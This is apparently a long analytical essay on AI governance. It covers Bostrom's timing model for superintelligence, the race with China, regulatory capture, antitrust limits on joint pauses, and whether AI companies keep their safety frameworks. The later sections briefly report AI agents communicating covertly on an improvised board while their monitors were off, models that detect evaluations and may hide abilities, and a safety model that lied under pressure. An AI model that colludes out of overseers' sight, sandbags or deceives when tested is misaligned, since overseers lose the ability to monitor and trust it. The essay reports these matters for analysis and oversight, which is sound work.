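Opponents of restraint argue that if governments slowed or licensed AGI development, people alive now would lose cures and prosperity, China would gain ground on the United States, and heavy rules would shield the biggest AI companies from competition. Some of these opponents expect AI to be very dangerous, while others call the danger a hoax.

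### What waiting costs people alive now

The most careful version of the argument about lost benefits comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed differential technological development in 2002. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does.

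The paper starts with a simple calculation. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If a safe superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 per year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

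This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, whereas many advocates of restraint want to launch later, when it is safer.

Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall while people wait. The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). People die at a rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 per year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

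*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first term is the time people expect to live before the launch. The second is the time after it, which only those who live to see the launch and survive it will enjoy. The best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Some of the results are:

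| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate or slow rate. Waiting achieves little if the risk hardly falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls quickly.

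In the model, the risk at launch is high even after the best possible wait. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but roughly 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch. With 8 billion people alive, a 19% risk amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths. The launch point is about 3% if the risk halves every year and 69% if it falls by only 1% a year.

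The answer therefore depends on how fast delay makes AI safer, which nobody knows. Somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could even use the model to support a ban. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the optimal delay under the model is more than 35 years, and if the risk never falls, it is best never to launch.

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety work speeds up once researchers have an AGI-capable system to study. One version assumes the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, then 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

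This is close to what Amodei wants, and it fits the earlier example, where a late delay helped most. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against an early slowdown or an indefinite ban than against pacing near the point of danger. But in the model, the catastrophic risk from the new system comes at launch, whereas the Hugging Face attack came before any launch.

### What the calculation leaves out

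Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction is a far greater loss if future generations count too, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view if they made extinction less likely.

Adding up years of life is also a strange way to compare outcomes. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can be read as the expected share of people killed. A launch that killed 97 people in every 100 and let the other three live for 1,400 years would then count as a small improvement, because the average would be 42 years per person (3% of 1,400). Hardly anyone would agree to such a launch. Later versions of the model give less weight to each extra year as lives get longer, which somewhat lengthens the recommended waits.

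Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients decide for themselves, whereas a developer would decide for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, because the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy do.

A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would use the surgery metaphor to promote acceleration and ignore everything the calculation assumes away. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

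The paper's warnings about badly designed pauses do not depend on these assumptions about life expectancy. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. A ban with an exception for national security could push AI work into the military. If chips and methods keep improving during a pause, capability could jump when it ends. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But that lead is only a few months, so such a pause would be short.

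### The race with China

President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that it would mean losing that lead to China. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race. The next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

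Trump has not always opposed precautions. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. In a phone call the next day, he called the warnings about AI a hoax but also said the country had to act prudently without stopping an industry, according to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, so he seems to object most firmly to slowing AI development.

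Trump made that call to Nvidia head Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang told the audience that AI companies could pause voluntarily if they felt out of control, and that predictions of catastrophe had no scientific basis. He also argued that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*.

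Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and its shares fell 3.4% that day as investors worried about a slowdown in spending. Huang is partly right, because some safety work makes a model more useful. But building safeguards also takes time. OpenAI paused Astra's training for about two weeks to work on them, and a developer in that position has to choose between working on safeguards and continuing to train.

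David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. Sacks thought they needed no new rules or permission to do so and had good commercial reasons to, since customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge product liability claims.

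Sacks's advice fits poorly with Trump's. If the two leading American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies would have a chance to catch up, which is what Trump wants to prevent. Sacks did note that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. He also said the companies believed their lead was growing because AI was speeding up their research, so he may have thought they could lose some of it and still stay ahead.

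Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump claimed a slowdown would please China, while Chinese state media called the idea an American containment strategy. Amodei's plan gives both views some support. Slower American development would narrow the American lead, but Amodei would also keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would widen it. Chinese leaders have little reason to welcome a slowdown meant to preserve an American advantage.

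The argument from rivalry assumes that whoever builds AGI first can control it. If they can't, winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it. Trump simply answers that robots will not take over the world.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Sacks also suspected Amodei and Altman of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

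Townhall's main economic point is that an audit is a fixed cost. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.03% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that earned $20 million. Liability, by contrast, depends on what a product does. Townhall finds it suspicious that Amodei's September essay asked for audits without mentioning product liability.

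The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the leading companies spend enormous sums on training because they fear being overtaken, and that an agreed slowdown would let them cut that spending safely. The article compares embedded evaluators to the published prices that American railway companies once lobbied for. Those prices stopped cartel members from secretly undercutting one another, and evaluators could similarly stop AI companies from secretly moving faster than agreed.

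People on the left share some of this suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article for the liberal magazine *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They still want AI companies to hold safety talks, but with a different structure.

These critics have good reason to examine who gains from a proposed rule, but a rule that benefits a large company can still protect the public. The American Conservative itself compares the supporters of pacing to bootleggers and Baptists. The comparison comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because they sold more illegal drink. Whether the Baptists were right about alcohol did not depend on whether the bootleggers profited.

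Opponents of restraint also disagree about who would profit. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation would secure Anthropic's dominance. Who would profit depends on details such as whether small companies have to follow the same rules as large ones.

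Sacks and both conservative publications also question METR's independence from Anthropic, though METR's October criticism of the company's risk report counts against the charge.

### Size thresholds and open models

The usual reply to the charge that safety rules protect incumbents is to exempt small developers. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical startup with $20 million in revenue would not have to publish a framework, however large its model.

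In October 2026, Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

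The objection to a fixed computing threshold is sound. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, so a rule written for a few very large companies would gradually reach much smaller ones. A revenue test avoids this, but it would exempt a startup that had raised billions of dollars and built a dangerous model before selling anything. Lawmakers could instead raise the threshold regularly, or exempt small companies only while their models stayed well behind the frontier.

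Size thresholds do less to help open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Meta is large enough to pay for any audit, but once other people have copies of a model, it could not meet a duty to monitor users or withdraw the model if it is dangerous. Townhall and The American Conservative suspect that the proposed rules would mainly hurt open models.

Open models can also help defenders. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. This is a real drawback of restricting models, though giving trusted defenders special access could reduce it. An attacker could also download GLM, so the example does not show that open models make people safer overall.

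### What competitors may agree on

The cartel charge is also a legal problem. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could look very much like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would promise each other not to develop or release products.

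Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how a pause works:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits what others produce |
| Companies promise each other to pause | High, because a court might treat the promise as illegal whatever the reason for it |

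Sacks is therefore right that Anthropic or OpenAI can slow down alone without an antitrust waiver. But features like firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, which would make a joint pause work, are also good evidence of an agreement. Safety may be a poor defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding endangered public safety, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

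Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could discourage companies from cooperating in other ways, such as testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this is clearly beneficial.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver Amodei requested in September as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such a discussion is closer to the core of what antitrust law prohibits than one about, for example, how to stop agents from escaping a test.

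Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint cannot go ahead if it shows only that competitors behaved alike. However, Anthropic had earlier said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and a court could see that as an invitation to agree.

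Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because defending it takes years and losing means paying three times the damages. Felstead points out that federal restraint does not bind state attorneys general. A friendly White House therefore cannot fully protect AI companies, and private plaintiffs such as the subscribers can also sue.

Guidance from regulators could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions raised the need to protect safety work between AI companies, according to Felstead. Felstead wants the guidance to explain when a pause would have its benefits weighed instead of being condemned automatically. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that Congress could specifically protect safety work, as it already protects companies that share information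 about cyber threats. Guidance would be quicker than a new law and leave less room for ordinary collusion, but it would not bind courts.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. But it would mean more regulation, which many opponents of restraint who worry about cartels would consider worse.

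Some opponents of heavy regulation prefer voluntary standards. One example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls this path to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Voluntary standards do not require newcomers to get a licence. Companies can abandon standards that turn out to be useless, but they can also abandon effective ones that cost too much.

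## Do companies keep the commitments they write?

A risk framework restrains a company only while the company follows it. Judging whether it does involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a commitment is specific enough to break, whether the company kept it, and whether outsiders would find out if it didn't. For example, a company can't break a promise to "consider" a pause, and it may have excellent security even if it publishes nothing about it.

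### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of what frameworks promise. It scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

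The twelve companies scored low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

One criterion, for example, is whether a company commits to stop developing or deploying a model when it can't put the required safeguards in place. The researchers score each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully it covers the point. Amazon got 25% because it promises several times not to deploy a dangerous model without appropriate safeguards, but never promises to stop developing one and doesn't make clear whether "deploy" includes use inside Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got 50%, the highest score on this criterion.

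The criterion makes up 20% of a group about putting risk limits into practice. That group makes up 65% of the risk analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total score. The criterion is worth 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25% of the total, so Amazon's score of 25% on it contributed about 0.8 points to its overall 18. Calculated the same way, Amazon's detailed account of its encryption and other security measures contributed 3.2 points. A reader who mainly wants to know whether a company would ever stop could reasonably rank the twelve differently.

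The gap between the best practice and the median is widest in governance, where the best practice reaches 75% and the median is 20%. Other industries have long used boards, risk officers and auditors, so companies could adopt these practices now. In risk analysis, even the best practice reaches only 39%, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet. For example, no company states a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

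Frameworks can also lose detail when companies revise them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave an example of one threshold, AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace, and named three internal councils that would govern the process. Version 3.0 dropped both the figure and the names. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but the final version six months later did not. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they point out that a company's practice can improve while its public document gets vaguer.

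The study has other limits. It measures only whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a precise threshold set far too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores also cover older versions of several frameworks, including Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

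In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what a single framework obliges anyone to do. They sorted its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that the framework requests evaluations for three of 24 categories of AI risk and demands them for none. Even for the requested evaluations, the chief executive decides what resources to provide.

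The finding about demands is partly true by definition, because Coggins and colleagues describe the framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file, and no company policy could demand anything in that sense. They also understate how independent the board's Safety and Security Committee was. They write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-led it, but he had left it in September 2024. Their more useful point is that nothing in the framework would stop OpenAI's leaders from skipping an evaluation. Only the board, a court or a regulator could do that, and California's SB 53 did not give regulators that role until January 2026.

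### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

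Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in a peer-reviewed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

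The companies scored worst by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. With three indicators and 16 companies, that works out to 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that companies had published, so these numbers do not measure the share of promises that companies kept. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its weights very well and had good reason not to say so, because a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had also had only five months to act.

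The method can also give companies too much credit. A company may earn a point for something it would have done anyway, and Wang and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether a commitment changed what a company did. They recommend that future commitments require a public report after, say, six months. Without such reports, the 54% figure mostly measures how much of their work companies chose to disclose.

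### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

An admission is better evidence of a broken commitment than an absence of documents. In October 2024, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several ways in which it had fallen short of the letter:

- It finished one set of evaluations three days late.
- It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder evaluations, the provisional tests it had started with.
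- In some tests, it might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Anthropic concluded that all of these posed minimal risk. It had used the three days to improve the tests, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

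Being three days late is trivial. The weak testing is more serious in principle, because a test that draws out too little of a model's ability can miss that the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic also investigated itself and judged the consequences, so the list may leave out problems the company was unwilling to admit.

Still, Anthropic could be three days late only because it had set itself a schedule. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic's 2025 policy was the only framework to score 100% for how often it required evaluations, because it set intervals in both time and computing power. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on that criterion. Companies can hardly miss deadlines they never set, so counting only admitted breaches would make the company with the most precise commitments look the least compliant.

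### Three disputed releases

Most allegations of broken commitments come from outside the companies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has challenged releases by xAI, OpenAI and Google. Gallagher presents the group's side of all three cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

xAI had made the promise that was easiest to check. Under its August 2025 framework, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act as agents, as coding models often do.

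xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. The threshold may have led xAI to make its model more honest, or only to make it pass the test. But if a company can decide which models a threshold covers once it knows their scores, the threshold hardly restrains it.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, is more about wording. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that this rating required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke its own framework and probably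 California's SB 53 as well.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework requires these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

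Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous, and neither did Zvi Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since one of its earlier, weaker models already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. According to Fortune (2026), it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but rated the model High as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and did not apply the extra safeguards. Taking precautions in both cases would have been more consistent. OpenAI also clarified its rule in the same report that announced the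 model, when it had the most to gain from a lenient reading.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as a claim some people had made.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

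The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

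That inference is plausible but unproven, and Google's answers come second-hand from the group that accused it. Some of the jump in the score could come from longer reasoning rather than a stronger underlying model. But the score more than doubled, which looks like a material increase either way, so Google was probably obliged to run a new evaluation.

Google had promised to evaluate such updates and may well have done so, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in its framework to publish the results. Whether Google kept its promise depends on how thorough the additional evaluations were, and nobody outside the company can tell.

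### What outsiders can see

The broadest regular attempt to judge AI companies from outside is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. No company did better than a C+ overall:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
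| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The rankings partly differ from SaferAI's, which put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, and Meta's describes threats more concretely. The Index also covers published research, tests, reported harms and the treatment of whistleblowers.

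The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made its largest donation in 2021, in cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Elon Musk was an early donor, though the failing grade given to his company, xAI, suggests that it did not receive favourable treatment as a result.

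The institute collects the evidence, but seven outside reviewers assign the grades. Six are academics: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some have taken strong public positions on the companies they grade, and Russell signed the superintelligence statement.

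One of the 37 indicators gives companies credit for endorsing that statement. That is a questionable measure of safety, but it can't have affected the result much. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would make up a sixtieth of the total. A bigger problem is that the reviewers choose their own weights, don't all grade every area and keep their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much one harsh or generous reviewer changed the result.

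The Index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so a critical report might never appear.

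Employees could fill some of that gap, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Even with a policy, employees may not feel free to use it. The reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

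The Hugging Face attack shows how much can go unnoticed under this assumption. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models it used internally, but later admitted that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved.

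The reviewers could not have known any of this from public documents, and OpenAI itself did not yet understand what its agents were doing. Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and disclosed, but a high grade for them is weak evidence that its monitors were switched on.

### Evidence that frameworks change what companies do

Frameworks can change how companies release their models. GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the most serious allegation, is also one of the better examples of a framework working. OpenAI's system card describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI activated the safeguards that go with that rating. These included automated monitoring and a system that reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users, which is inconvenient for some paying customers. The dispute is about one missing set of protections, and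 nobody denies that the rating led to others.

Both companies have added costly or restrictive protections without being sure that the model needed them, as Anthropic did when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026 as a model approached its Critical threshold, and its board committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

Each company also had other reasons to act. A cyberattack carried out with GPT-5.3-Codex would have been terrible publicity, so OpenAI might have restricted the model even without a framework. The strongest protections arrived together with the rating that called for them, which makes the framework a more likely cause, but nobody can observe what a company would have done without one.

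Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This is good evidence that frameworks have some force, because a rule that nobody intended to follow would not create that pressure. Unfortunately, the pressure affects the judgement that outsiders are least able to check, which is whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky does not believe that it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

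Publishing evaluations, including embarrassing ones, has made companies easier to hold to account. The Midas Project based its case against GPT-5.3-Codex largely on OpenAI's own safety report, where OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. If OpenAI had published nothing, outsiders would not have known there was anything to dispute. Critics therefore tend to find the most fault with the companies that disclose the most, which is another reason to be careful about comparing companies by the number of complaints against them.

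However, the Index's reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model could help people do dangerous things. Anthropic had run such a trial on Opus 4 only a year earlier, so companies do not always keep up good practice. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, so a company that follows its current framework may still be doing less than it promised two years ago. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the changes to these pledges as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

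An auditor with access to internal records could check much of what documents leave open, such as whether an evaluation took place or a monitor was running. A few companies have promised similar reviews. G42 commits to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could therefore approve a careless evaluation as long as Anthropic had done it on time.

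An audit also checks a company only against what its document requires. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and OpenAI did much the same five months later. Gallagher considers Anthropic's framework much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thinks an auditor would probably find the company in compliance because the framework is so easy to comply with.

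Gallagher prefers the model of financial accounting, in which companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. In the United States, an independent board of experts sets the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to specify the best standards, but an expert board could revise its rules more quickly than a legislature. Such a board could also decide what an ambiguous rule means before a company releases a model. No independent body could do that when OpenAI and its critics disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex.

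## Can danger be measured in time?

Every framework is based on the assumption that tests will reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests on schedule, but that helps little if the tests reveal the ability only after the harm is done.

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while effective computing power could still grow sixfold before a model crossed the danger threshold. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this safety buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one.

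A buffer also lasts less time when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold, so a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the same buffer would last less than five months.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. In early 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could judge how often to take harmful actions for them to be most effective. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the test drew out so little of the model's ability that it undermined confidence in the result, and Anthropic had no alternative test.

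High scores cause a different problem, because a saturated test can't distinguish a model that just passes from one that is far more capable. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk report.

OpenAI had similar trouble with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. The new test was informative, but OpenAI had to build it while already deciding what to do with the model.

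Small choices in a test's design can also change the result. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 post that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers. A model that handles a user's first message well may respond badly by the fifth, so a test with only one message can miss the danger.

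Companies can be wrong about their safeguards too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 133 million chats by Anthropic's contractors ran without the biological weapons classifiers the company had introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic took eleven months to notice and fix the gap, which lasted until April 2026. Even when safeguards are prepared in advance, someone has to keep checking that they are on.

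### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also reliable only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. February's *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it thinks evaluators are watching, or hide an ability that would trigger restrictions. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and lists this possibility as a limitation of its whole argument about misalignment.

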